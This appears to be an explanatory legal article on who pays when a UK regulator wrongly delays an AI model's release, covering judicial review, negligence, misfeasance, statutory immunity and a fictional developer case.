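# Who pays when a UK regulator wrongly delays an AI model's release: immunity, cross-undertakings and compensation

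## Release holds in the UK and the losses they cause

A release hold is an order or injunction by which a public body temporarily stops or suspends the release of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. This section concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. A handful of companies build them, most of them based in the United States and China. A developer can release a model to the public in its own app, let other firms' software use it over the internet, sell access through cloud hosts such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), or, with an "open-weight" model, publish the model's files for anyone to download. A hold may close one or all of these channels.

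The main argument for holding back an AI model is that nobody can reliably recall it once people have copied it widely, and a few days on the market may be long enough for criminals to put a dangerous model to use. But if a public body keeps a safe model off the market for a month, the developer loses a month of sales, and customers who had planned around the launch have to plan again. Under UK law, those losses stay with the people who suffer them unless a rule shifts them to someone else. The possible routes are an ordinary claim for damages, a promise the public body made to a court, a human rights award, and a compensation scheme in an Act of Parliament.

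As of early December 2026, no UK body has a general power to hold back a frontier model's release, so the question of who pays for a wrongful delay is still partly hypothetical. Two parliamentary committees asked for something similar to such a power that autumn. Regulators in other fields, such as the Financial Conduct Authority for financial firms, can already stop businesses from selling things, and most of the law on who pays when a regulator errs comes from those fields.

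### What UK bodies can do now

The UK body that comes closest to regulating AI model releases is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government institute that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, but it is not a regulator. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that developers engage with AISI voluntarily and that it has no statutory power. If AISI's testers found something alarming just before a launch, they could tell the developer, warn ministers and ask for a delay, but the developer could still go ahead.

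The same committee of MPs and peers found that UK regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block a release they think carries unacceptable risks. The laws that cover AI apply mainly when someone uses a system, and they place more responsibility on the user than on the designer.

Ministers had not changed this by the start of December. Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, told MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" with AI, and he set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he offered the companies AISI's expertise to support independent evaluation of their models, an offer they remain free to decline. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* describes a commitment to push for major safeguards before the G20 summit he will host in Manchester in November 2027,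 and mentions no bill.

The two committees want more than offers. The human rights committee called for a single statutory AI regulator, and Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that the committee's proposals could require developers to get approval before releasing high-risk systems. A developer would then have no right to launch until the regulator agreed, so a slow or wrong refusal would cost it the same month of sales even though nobody had ordered it to stop.

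The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came closer to proposing a hold in the strict sense in its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for Growth*. Developers had assured the Committee that they would not release unsafe models, but it had also heard that each company applies its own safety threshold and judges whether its own system meets it. According to a summary by the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), the Committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require outside checks of developers' safety claims, order a pause in high-risk training or tests, delay or forbid a model's deployment, and suspend a running service if nobody can control its risks. Material changes in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment, so a model that had been on sale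 for months could also be suspended.

Under this plan, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the new regulator would enforce the result. A needless hold could therefore result from a faulty AISI test, which the regulator had every reason to trust, combined with a limit that a minister had set too tightly. This division of labour would matter to a developer seeking compensation, because quite possibly none of the three public bodies would have done anything wrong.

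The Committee's proposals on money, as SCL sets them out, concern redress for individuals and clearer responsibility across the chain of firms that build and use AI. SCL's summary doesn't mention paying a developer whose model the regulator held without good reason. The Committee thinks firms are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and "with what right of challenge". But UK law treats a right to challenge an order as quite separate from a right to payment for having obeyed it.

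### The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which touches AI, was already before Parliament. It tightens the security duties of essential services such as energy, health and water, and extends them to data centres and to firms that manage other companies' IT. The bill began in the Commons, and UK Parliament's list of its papers has a Lords entry from June 2026. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI, and accounts of what it permits differ sharply.

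Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article for the news site UnHerd, described a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that do not comply. On her reading, a developer could be covered if an energy company or a data centre used its model, since that might make the developer a critical supplier. Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the radio station LBC, described a much narrower power to gather information when an incident arises from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. He thought this too weak, arguing that nobody can lose oversight they never had. He also recounted that when Dame Chi Onwurah MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture,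 the minister said he might have to write to her.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government's stated purpose is to learn how AI cyber incidents occur and stop them from happening again, and that secondary legislation and consultation with industry will follow. That is consistent with both Smith's and Miller's readings of the clause. Smith opposed the amendment and wrote within a week of its appearance, while Miller wanted stricter rules and wrote after a Commons debate, so each had some reason to describe the clause as they did. Both descriptions may be fair if the clause gives ministers a wide power and leaves the detail to regulations. The disagreement matters less than it first appears for a developer worried about its launch date. Powers to inspect a company, test its systems and demand information are not powers to stop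 a release, although a duty to run tests could slow one.

The government had also resisted proposals closer to a hold, including Lord Clement-Jones's "kill switch" amendment. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, ministers reasoned that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking access at home would not stop people elsewhere from building or misusing the models. In the Commons, Alex Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) proposed emergency powers for the Secretary of State. These would have required reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in a data centre had already caused, or helped to cause, a compromise of a network, so they would have posed little threat to a developer with an unreleased model. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko sought three amendments connected with statutory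 powers for AISI, and Lord Birt wanted a single cyber regulator, which the government was rejecting. In November, the Business Committee found that AISI still depended on voluntary cooperation.

By late November MPs had debated the bill again, with the passage on AI agents that the Lords had added. At the start of December ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called it "upcoming", so it had probably not yet become law. Whether the bill shields public bodies from claims for damages, or compensates anybody, will depend on its final wording and later regulations. Miller's account covers neither point.

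### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The nearest real case happened in the US. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Department of Commerce placed export controls on both, citing national security concerns about ways to bypass their safeguards. Fable 5 was the public model, built on Mythos 5, a more capable cybersecurity system.

According to Free Press Journal, the order required Anthropic to restrict access to the two models only for foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. NDTV Profit (2026) reported that the restriction applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide.

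The order concerned foreign nationals, and Anthropic complied by shutting down worldwide. If anyone claimed for the loss, the government would argue that Anthropic had itself chosen to cut off its American customers, and Anthropic would reply that it had no narrower way to comply. A UK hold could lead to the same dispute. A developer that could not reliably separate British users from Irish ones might delay its whole European launch, then ask the British regulator to pay for the entire loss.

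The US government eased the controls in stages, approving the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. Access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), published in The Next Web, reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement and that Anthropic in return agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic had also trained a new safeguard, which it says blocks the technique that prompted the order in more than 99 per cent of cases.

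Anthropic said its tests showed that less capable models, some of them from rival companies, did the same things that had alarmed the government. If so, the suspension did little for safety, because anyone with bad intentions could have used another model. But Anthropic also strengthened its safeguards during the suspension, which a government lawyer would cite as proof that there was room for improvement. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". The company could use that finding to argue that the old safeguards were adequate, while the government could use it to argue that the suspension led to strong new ones. Generally, a developer that changes its model to end a hold will find it very hard to show afterwards that the hold was unnecessary.

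NDTV Profit called the shutdown commercially costly without estimating the loss, and mentioned critics who thought it had given valuable time to Chinese open-source developers. Neither NDTV Profit nor Free Press Journal mentions any claim against the government or any payment by it. Anthropic's public statement thanked its users for their patience and everyone who had worked with it on bringing the models back. The thanks may have been sincere, but one would also expect them from a company that will need the same department's goodwill for its next model.

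The episode is only a partial guide to a release hold in the UK, because it was an export control, under American law, on a model that Anthropic had already released. Customers had begun to use Fable 5, so the order interrupted an existing business, and the evidence of loss (cancelled work, lost subscriptions) would be of a kind courts are used to assessing. A hold before launch prevents a business from starting, so estimating what it would have earned involves much more guesswork.

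In the same month, while Fable 5 was still off the market, the government made what NDTV Profit described as a similar request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited the first rollout to "a small group of trusted partners" and cautioned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". Because this restriction came before general release, it was closer to a delayed launch than Fable 5's removal was, but the government had not ordered it. A developer that agrees to wait would struggle to recover its losses from whoever asked, because a court has no order to strike down and the delay is formally the developer's own decision. It is doubtful how free OpenAI's decision was, since the same government had taken a competitor's model off the market two weeks earlier. Still, AISI can only make requests, so a developer that postpones a UK launch because AISI asked bears the cost itself.

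### Who loses when a hold is unjustified

The developer's loss is the most visible. It loses sales during the hold and part of a lead over competitors that may last only a few months, and it may owe refunds or penalties under contracts it can no longer perform. A foreign developer, unlike a British manufacturer, can leave the UK out of its next launch, as some already do.

Customers may also suffer losses out of proportion to what they paid. A firm that spends a few thousand pounds a month on a model may have built a whole product on it. The disruption can also outlast the hold, as it did with Fable 5. When the model came back on 1 July, Anthropic included it in its Pro, Max and Team plans for only half of a subscriber's weekly usage limit, and only until 7 July, after which subscribers had to draw on usage credits. Anthropic promised to restore the model on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft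 Foundry "as quickly as possible", but gave no date. A cloud host waiting for a model loses its share of the sales, and perhaps the use of machines it had set aside.

The public's loss is harder to see, and nobody will seek payment for it. Smith gives the example of a flaw that somebody found that same week, using OpenAI's tools, in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Defenders will find such flaws a month later if they get the tools a month late. The Business Committee calculated from OECD productivity estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, though the part that depends on any one model arriving in March rather than April must be very small.

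Some customers will buy a rival's model during the hold, so part of what the developer loses goes to the rival and is not a loss to the country. The public loses the use of a safe model when a regulator is too cautious, and benefits when a hold keeps a dangerous model from being released. Taxpayers would pay any compensation to the developer.

### Unlawful, mistaken and bad-faith holds

The legal consequences of an "unjustified" hold depend on what is meant by unjustified. A hold is unlawful if a court finds it invalid, for example because the public body lacked the power to impose it or acted unfairly. A developer can seek that finding through judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public decision was lawful. The court can cancel the decision, but it does not award damages merely because the decision was unlawful.

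A mistaken hold was lawful on the evidence at the time, but later testing shows it was not needed. A hold in bad faith is a dishonest or knowingly improper use of the power. It is also unlawful, but is defined separately here for two reasons. Acts that protect public bodies from damages claims usually make an exception for bad faith, and the English tort of misfeasance in public office covers loss caused by officials who deliberately or recklessly abuse their powers.

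A hold on a dangerous model can be unlawful, for example if the regulator denied the developer a hearing, even though the public is better off for it. A regulator can also follow every step correctly and lawfully hold a harmless model. Because testing frontier models is uncertain, an honest and competent regulator will probably hold harmless models lawfully more often than it holds dangerous ones unlawfully. Lawful holds on harmless models are awkward for the law because the developer loses as much money as it would from an unlawful hold, but no one broke a rule.

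A fictional case helps to distinguish these. Northmoor, a developer, plans to release a model, Heron, in the UK and the US on 1 March. By then Parliament has created a testing body of the sort the Business Committee proposed, with power to delay deployment. On the morning of 1 March the body orders Northmoor to hold the UK release for 30 days. The US launch goes ahead, and British customers get Heron, unchanged, on 31 March. Northmoor had already signed contracts with a dozen UK firms. One of them, Pellow, makes software for doctors' surgeries and has built its spring product on Heron. A cloud host has reserved machines for the launch. Northmoor loses a month of UK sales, and the amount takes some work to calculate. Pellow releases its product late, and the host's machines stand idle.

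All of that is the same in three versions of the story, which differ in how the testing body came to make its order.

| Version | What the testing body did | What comes out later |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | Its tests raised a concern. It ordered the hold without showing Northmoor the results or giving it a chance to reply. | A court finds the procedure unfair and the order invalid. It does not decide whether Heron was dangerous. |
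| Mistaken | Its tests suggested that Heron could help to attack computer networks. It showed Northmoor the results, considered the reply and acted within its powers. | Two days before the hold runs out, the testers trace the result to a fault in their own equipment. Heron was safe all along. |
| Bad faith | A senior official knew that Heron had passed every test, and ordered the hold to punish Northmoor for criticising the body in public. | Internal messages reveal what the official knew and why the official acted. |

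In the unlawful version, the court gives judgment in June, more than two months after Heron went on sale in the UK, so there is no longer a hold to cancel. In the mistaken version, Northmoor gets no judgment, only a letter from the testing body explaining what went wrong with the equipment.

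## Suing a public body over a mistaken decision: the ordinary law

Neither Northmoor's June judgment nor the letter about the faulty equipment would by itself bring it any money. English law gives no general right to damages for a public body's unlawful acts, let alone for its honest mistakes. A claimant must establish a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) or find an Act that provides for payment. The Law Commission, the official law reform body, once proposed widening the right to damages but dropped the idea.

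The leading case on this rule is *X v Bedfordshire County Council* (1995), in which the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, decided a group of claims about child protection and schooling. The case note *Trent Strategic Health Authority v Jain and Another* summarises it as holding that a breach of statutory duty does not ordinarily, by itself, give rise to a claim for damages. Lord Browne-Wilkinson added that carelessness in carrying out a statutory duty is not enough either, unless the Act gives a right to sue or the body owed the claimant a duty of care.

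### Judicial review and legal costs

Northmoor's lawyers would probably begin with judicial review. They would have to apply promptly, and within three months at the latest. A judge could suspend the hold until the full hearing. At that hearing, a judge who agreed with Northmoor could cancel the order, declare it unlawful or tell the testing body to decide again. For a hold of 30 days, only the suspension has much commercial value, and a judge with a few days to read the papers will be reluctant to release a model that the testers consider dangerous.

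Northmoor could add a claim for damages to its application, but under the Senior Courts Act 1981 the judge could award them only if Northmoor would have won them in an ordinary action. The Act also generally requires the judge to refuse any remedy if a proper procedure would very probably have led to much the same result. In the unlawful version, the testing body would therefore argue that it would have held Heron whatever Northmoor had said in reply.

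A successful challenger usually recovers a good part of its legal costs. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *The London Metal Exchange v Office of Fair Trading* (2006) shows how much that is worth. The London Metal Exchange (LME) planned to open its electronic trading platform at 1 am from 1 March 2006, to catch the Asian trading day. Spectron, a smaller rival, said the longer hours would drive its platform out of the market. On 27 February the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), the competition regulator of the time, directed the LME to keep to its existing hours of 7 am to 7 pm while it investigated. The direction was in effect a hold, and it was the first the OFT had given in the six years it had held the power.

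Two days later, Spectron told its customers that it had asked the OFT to withdraw the direction because of the bad publicity. It then told the OFT that it wanted the direction to stay. Meanwhile, the OFT had begun to make the enquiries it had not made before. The LME appealed on 26 April, a day before the deadline. On 15 May the OFT withdrew the direction, leaving only the question of who should pay the legal costs.

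The tribunal found that the OFT had relied entirely on uncorroborated information from Spectron, which had an obvious interest in the outcome. The OFT could have demanded information by formal notice, in which case knowingly or recklessly giving false answers would have been a crime, but it started doing so on this question only after it had imposed the ban. The facts that led it to change its mind had all been available by late November 2005, so the urgency was "entirely of its own making". The tribunal called the process "superficial and flawed". A testing body could easily make the same mistake if it acted on a competing developer's uncorroborated warning about a new model.

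The OFT argued that it was still learning how to use the power and that paying costs would deter it from using it again. The tribunal did not accept that the LME should pay for the OFT to learn, and thought that a regulator with decent evidence had little reason to be deterred.

But the Competition Appeal Tribunal awarded the LME only the reasonable cost of preparing its appeal, attending one short hearing and applying for costs. The LME could not recover what it had spent since February on persuading the OFT to lift the ban, because that work was part of the OFT's own procedure, not the appeal. According to The Independent's *Appeal body attacks OFT over curbs on Metal Exchange*, the LME had sought £250,000. The parties eventually settled the amount, and the Tribunal's consent order of December 2006 does not state it. The longer hours began on 1 June, three months late, and the award covered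 none of the trading the LME had missed. Finextra's *Competition watchdog ends LME probe* reports that the OFT later closed its whole four-year investigation unconditionally.

The tribunal also observed that if the OFT had withdrawn the direction before the deadline for appealing, the LME could not have recovered any costs. This matters for Northmoor in the mistaken version, where the testers discover their fault on 29 March. If Northmoor has not gone to court by then, it must bear what it spent on engineers and lawyers to convince the testing body. If it has gone to court, it can ask for the cost of the proceedings, but the testing body will reply that its process was sound and only its equipment failed. Northmoor's best answer would be that a routine check would have revealed the fault before 1 March, much as the OFT could have learned what it needed to know from a few letters to customers.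 Its prospects would also depend on whether Parliament had given developers an appeal to a specialist tribunal, as the LME had, or left them to judicial review.

### The test for negligence

Northmoor would first consider a negligence claim to recover its lost sales. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and so caused a kind of loss that the courts will compensate. Claims against regulators nearly always fail because the claimant can't establish a duty of care.

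For many years, judges decided whether a defendant owed a duty of care by asking three questions from *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), a case about auditors: whether the defendant could have foreseen the damage, whether its relationship with the claimant was close enough, and whether it would be fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty. The last question let judges weigh public policy. An article in the New Law Journal lists the usual reasons for refusing to impose a duty: litigation would divert public money, officials would work too defensively, and the courts would face a flood of claims.

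The Supreme Court changed the approach in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018). Police officers had knocked over Mrs Robinson, an elderly passer-by, while arresting a suspected drug dealer, and she sued and won. Lord Reed said that judges should apply settled law where it exists and extend it cautiously where it does not, rather than put the three questions in every case. Public bodies generally owe the same duties as private people, unless an Act provides otherwise. In *Poole Borough Council v GN* (2019), two children sued a council for not protecting them from abusive neighbours, and lost. A public body does not owe a duty of care merely because it has powers that could have prevented the harm, though it may owe one if it has taken on responsibility towards the claimant.

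*Robinson* helps a developer in one respect. A testing body that orders a hold causes the loss by its own act, as the police officers did, so it cannot avoid liability simply by arguing that liability would be bad policy. But private people rarely owe a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. A contractor who carelessly cuts a power cable need not pay a nearby factory for a day's lost output, as long as the cut damages nothing that belongs to the factory. A hold on Heron likewise loses Northmoor sales but damages none of its property.

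### Jain and the nursing home

The nearest English case to an unjustified hold is *Trent Strategic Health Authority v Jain*, which the House of Lords decided in January 2009. Ashok and Nisha Jain had run a nursing home in Nottingham for nine years, according to the Law Gazette's *Negligence*. The Registered Homes Act 1984 let a health authority ask a single magistrate to cancel a home's registration at once if patients would otherwise be at serious risk. Nottingham Health Authority did this on 1 October 1998 without telling the Jains. According to Sandland's *Policing Care in the House of Lords*, the home had closed within 24 hours and the authority had moved out its 33 residents, who all had mental health problems and whose average age was over 80. The authority was mainly worried about building works.

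The Jains could appeal to a tribunal, but they could not suspend the order in the meantime, and the tribunal did not hear them for four months. Divorcing Reality's *Trent Health Authority Guilty of Abuse of Power but No Redress* (2009), a blog post that reproduces part of Lord Scott's speech in the House of Lords, describes the hearing. After hearing the authority's evidence, the tribunal did not need to hear the Jains'. It found that the authority had put irrelevant and prejudicial material before the magistrate, hinted at abuse without evidence, and wrongly suggested that the Jains had broken regulations. Some of the authority's complaints had substance, but none justified closing the home immediately. There was "no justification whatever" for failing to warn the owners, but the tribunal found "no bad faith".

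The Jains had won completely but gained almost nothing. The tribunal could not order the authority to pay their legal costs, so they did worse than the LME on this point. With no income, they had fallen behind on their payments, and the bank sold both the nursing home and their own house at forced-sale prices.

The owners sued the authority for negligence. The High Court judge found that it owed them a duty of care, but the Court of Appeal disagreed by two to one, as Warner (2008) reports in *Do thy duty*, and the House of Lords unanimously ruled against the owners. Lord Scott gave two reasons. First, Parliament had created the power to protect residents, whose interests might conflict with the owners', and an authority that also had to look after the owners' finances might hesitate when residents needed it to act. Second, the authority had applied to a court, and one party to litigation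 does not generally owe the other a duty of care. Sandland thought the result unsurprising, given the earlier decisions. Four of the five law lords said they regretted it. The official report, ICLR's *Jain and another v Trent Strategic Health Authority* (2009), includes "slipshod investigation" in its catchwords.

Lord Scott's point about protection fits a release hold very closely, with the public in place of the residents and Northmoor in place of the owners. A testing body would be given its powers to protect people from dangerous models, and sometimes it could do so only by overriding a developer's interest in launching. His point about litigation would matter only if the testing body had to seek an injunction. A High Court judge could then, as he noted, ask it to promise to pay for any losses, which the magistrate could not do.

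So Northmoor would probably lose in negligence in both the unlawful and the mistaken versions, even if it proved that someone had been careless. Since *Robinson*, a judge would worry less about inhibiting officials and rely more on the fact that the loss is purely financial and that the power exists to protect other people. Pellow and the cloud host would have even less chance, because the testing body had no dealings with them.

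Northmoor could still argue that looking after a testing rig, unlike deciding how much risk the public should run, is a technical job rather than a matter of judgment, and that a private laboratory would have to do it properly. In *X v Bedfordshire*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson distinguished the decision to undertake a task from its practical performance, and was prepared to apply the ordinary test for a duty of care to the performance. But a private laboratory mainly owes care to the client who commissioned the test. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock* (1996), the House of Lords found that a surveyors' society that inspected ships for safety owed no duty to cargo owners, partly because it worked for the public good. Northmoor would have to explain why a body that tests models for the same reason should be treated differently.

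The Jains could not use the Human Rights Act 1998, which was not yet in force when the home closed, so in July 2009 they complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the loss of their possessions, the lack of any remedy and the unfairness of the procedure. The court's *Jain v. the United Kingdom* (2010) records that the government settled before the court had ruled. The government paid the Jains £733,500 for their losses and expenses, and paid the health authority £120,926.25 for its legal costs, which the Jains had included among their losses. This was more than eleven years after the magistrate's order. A settlement creates no precedent, but a government that was confident of winning would probably have offered less.

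### Inspectors, advice and a slow minister

The Court of Appeal decided a similar case in 1998, before *Jain*. According to the case note *Harris v Evans and Health and Safety Executive*, a health and safety inspector made negligently excessive demands of people who ran bungee jumps, and the court found that he owed them no duty of care because his duty was to the public. One of the judges was Sir Richard Scott, who later, as Lord Scott, gave the main speech in *Jain*. The case would make it harder for a developer to sue AISI instead of the regulator, because under the Business Committee's plan a careless AISI tester would be in much the same position as the inspector.

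Yet less than two years earlier the same court had made a council pay for an inspector's carelessness in *Welton & Anor v North Cornwall District Council* (1996). Mr and Mrs Welton ran a guest house in Port Isaac. In October 1990 an environmental health officer arrived unannounced, told Mrs Welton to make thirteen changes and threatened to close the business if she did not. She had to build an extension for the laundry and take up a slate floor in superb condition. The officer came back at least four or five times to approve the work, but never put his demands in writing, although she asked repeatedly. The trial judge found that 90 per cent of the work was unnecessary. The parties agreed on damages of £34,000 if the council was liable, and the Court of Appeal held that it was.

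The Weltons won under the rule in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), which can make someone liable for financial loss caused by a careless statement if they took responsibility for it and knew that a particular person would rely on it. Lord Justice Rose thought the rule would not normally cover formal enforcement, such as serving notices or seeking closure orders, if the fear of being sued might discourage a council from doing its duty. He thought the same of advice given as part of a council's ordinary enforcement work. But the officer had gone outside the legislation by inventing requirements and threatening closure to enforce them. The Food Safety Act 1990 protected him personally if he had acted honestly, but expressly left the council liable for what he did.

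Both decisions can probably stand after *Robinson* and *Poole*. Lord Justice Rose relied on a rule that applies equally to private people and doubted whether he needed to consider policy at all, which is close to how the Supreme Court now reasons. But *Poole* makes *Welton* harder to use, because the Supreme Court did not accept that a council takes on responsibility for people merely by investigating their problems and monitoring them. Mrs Welton could point to something more, a detailed list of demands and months of supervision, but a developer that receives a formal order probably cannot. Even when *Welton* was decided, Lord Justice Ward called it "special to its own facts".

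*Lonrho v Tebbit* (1992) is a weaker precedent because the court did not decide whether the minister owed the claimant a duty. Lonrho, a conglomerate, wanted to take over House of Fraser, which owned Harrods, and had promised the government not to raise its shareholding above 30 per cent. In 1985, after the competition authorities had found no objection to a takeover, the trade secretary, Norman Tebbit, released Lonrho from its promise, but by then a rival bidder had bought control. Lonrho sued over the delay. The Court of Appeal refused to throw the claim out before trial because it was at least arguable that a minister owes a duty to lift a restriction promptly once the public no longer needs it.

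Today a court would ask what Mr Tebbit had done to take on responsibility for Lonrho's profits, and after *Poole* his power to release the company would not be enough by itself. Lonrho could still argue that nobody needed protection by the time of the delay, so there was no conflict of the kind that defeated the Jains. A developer might also argue that a body that leaves its own restriction in place is doing harm, not just failing to help. But it would be unwise to rely on either argument.

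Northmoor also has very little delay to complain about, since even a complete victory would cover only the last two days of the hold. It could complain of a much longer delay if the testers had found the fault on 5 March and told nobody for three weeks.

### Misfeasance in public office

In the bad-faith version, Northmoor can sue for misfeasance in public office, a tort meant for such cases. The modern law comes from *Three Rivers District Council v Bank of England (No 3)*, which the House of Lords decided in two stages, in 2000 and 2001. The claimants had deposits with the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which collapsed in 1991. They sued the Bank of England, then the banking supervisor, for misfeasance because an Act protected it from claims over honest mistakes, much as another Act now protects the Financial Conduct Authority.

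The defendant must be a public officer who was using, or purporting to use, the powers of the office. The claimant must prove either that the officer meant to injure the claimant, or that the officer knew the act was unlawful and would probably harm the claimant or a group to which the claimant belonged. Reckless indifference is enough, but only if the officer actually saw the risk and went ahead regardless. It is not enough that a competent officer would have seen it. The claimant must also prove that the abuse caused a real loss.

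Such proof is rare. The public body itself holds most of the evidence of what its officials were thinking, and lawyers should not allege dishonesty without supporting evidence. Judges expect strong evidence before finding an official dishonest, since incompetence is usually the more likely explanation. The authority in *Jain* misled a magistrate and ruined a family's business, but the tribunal found no bad faith. The BCCI claimants persuaded the House of Lords to let their case go to trial, then dropped it in November 2005 after nearly two years in court.

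A misfeasance claim by Northmoor would fail in the mistaken version, because everyone was honest. It would also fail in the unlawful version unless someone at the testing body knew that the rules entitled Northmoor to a reply, or suspected it and did not care, and also saw that the hold would probably cost Northmoor money. An official who had forgotten the rule would not be liable for misfeasance.

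In the bad-faith version, the internal messages prove nearly everything Northmoor needs. The testing body would normally be liable for what its official did, and Northmoor could claim its lost sales. Judges can also award extra damages to punish oppressive conduct by public officials. Even Pellow might succeed, if the official knew that the hold would probably hurt British firms that had ordered Heron.

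Real cases are rarely this clear. Suppose the official disliked Northmoor but also had a test result that looked slightly worrying. The testing body would argue that anyone would have ordered the hold because of that result. Northmoor would have to prove that the result was a pretext, which is much harder than showing that the official was rude about the company in an email.

### Delay at an official's request

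In the examples so far, the testing body has made an order. Suppose instead that an official rings Northmoor on the last day of February, says the testers are worried, and asks it to delay the release by a month. Northmoor agrees, and at the end of March the testers find the fault in their equipment.

Judicial review is now much less useful. Judges can sometimes review informal pressure, but there is no order for them to cancel, as with OpenAI's limited rollout of GPT-5.6. For the same reason, Northmoor probably couldn't use any right the law gives developers to appeal against orders.

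A negligence claim may become slightly more promising, because the facts are now closer to *Welton*. The Weltons' barrister argued that the officer, by making his demands informally, had denied them the legal remedies they would have had against formal demands. Northmoor could argue the same if the official told it exactly what to change in Heron, said a hold would follow if it did not, and checked the work as it went along.

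But a frontier developer is very different from the couple with a guest house in *Welton*, where the officer knew that Mrs Welton would rely on what he told her without making her own enquiries. Northmoor has its own safety team, which probably knows Heron better than anyone at the testing body does, and a judge would ask why it did not check. If the testing body had made only a brief, polite request, without a list of demands or a threat, the case would be even less like *Welton*.

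AISI differs again because it cannot credibly threaten a hold. However, it has no statutory duties that a claim could interfere with, so it would lack one of the arguments that protect regulators. A claim would depend on whether AISI had taken responsibility towards the developer for the accuracy of its results. Because AISI tests models by agreement, a sentence in the agreement disclaiming that responsibility would probably defeat the claim. The Weltons' own barrister accepted that the council could have protected itself with a suitable disclaimer if it had clearly separated its advice from its legal requirements.

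An official who invented a danger to make Northmoor wait could probably still commit misfeasance, because misfeasance depends on how the official used the office, whatever form the request took. The misfeasance would be harder to prove, because a telephone call leaves less evidence than an order with written reasons.

Northmoor could ask the official to put the request in a formal order, which it could then challenge. If the order was ill-founded, Northmoor would have some hope of recovering its costs. But a formal order would probably become public, and Northmoor might rather lose a month's sales quietly than launch Heron during a dispute about whether it is safe.

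## Statutory immunity: how the Financial Conduct Authority's protection works

If the testing body had the same legal protection as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a judge would dismiss Northmoor's negligence claim without asking whether anyone owed it a duty of care. The FCA can order a financial firm to stop selling a product or taking on customers, immediately if it thinks that necessary, and the firm cannot normally claim damages even if the FCA was careless. The protection comes from paragraph 25 of Schedule 1ZA to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Parliament added that schedule in 2012, when it replaced the Financial Services Authority, which had a similar immunity. Anyone drafting a bill for an AI regulator would probably start from paragraph 25.

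### Paragraph 25, clause by clause

Paragraph 25 begins by listing who is not "liable in damages" for what they do, or fail to do, in carrying out the FCA's functions. The list covers the FCA itself, anyone who is or is acting as a member, officer or member of staff, and anyone vicariously liable for such a person, meaning legally responsible for that person's wrongs as an employer usually is. Because staff are covered, a claimant cannot get round the immunity by suing the official who signed the order.

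That last item protects, for example, an accountancy firm that lends the FCA an analyst for six months. Without it, a claimant who could not sue the FCA or the analyst could sue the firm instead. If the FCA buys a report from an outside laboratory, the immunity may not cover the laboratory's scientists, because they are not obviously acting as FCA staff. A testing body that bought specialist tests from private firms would have to deal with this in its Act or its contracts.

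The immunity covers the "discharge, or purported discharge" of the FCA's functions, which are the jobs Parliament has given it, such as authorising, supervising and investigating firms. "Purported" extends the immunity to cases where the FCA claims a power it does not have or uses a real power wrongly. Without that word, a claimant would argue that an unlawful order was not part of the FCA's functions, and the immunity would be lost whenever a court found against the regulator. The immunity would therefore still apply after the June judgment against the hold on Heron. It must have some limit, though, because an FCA supervisor who knocks over a cyclist on the way to a meeting is not carrying out a supervisory function at the time.

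Two further sub-paragraphs extend the immunity to work that might otherwise fall outside the FCA's functions, including its regulation of payment systems. The explanatory notes to the *Financial Services Act 2012* (2012) confirm that the immunity also applies when FCA staff investigate on behalf of the Bank of England or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, a point Parliament evidently preferred not to leave to the courts.

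The immunity covers more than negligence. On its ordinary meaning, it would also defeat a claim over a public warning that damaged a firm's reputation, or over confidential information that the FCA carelessly leaked. For an AI developer, a leak could be much worse than a hold on release. If a testing body with this protection lost an unreleased model's files to hackers, the developer might have no claim for damages.

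The immunity has two exceptions. The first applies if the claimant shows that the act or omission was in bad faith. In *Melton Medes v Securities and Investments Board* (1995), a case about an earlier financial regulator, the High Court took bad faith to mean either malice or knowing that one has no power to make the decision. The exception only lifts the immunity, so the claimant still needs a tort to sue on, which in practice is misfeasance in public office. In the bad-faith version of the Heron story, Northmoor's misfeasance claim would go ahead, and the official who ordered the hold could be personally liable.

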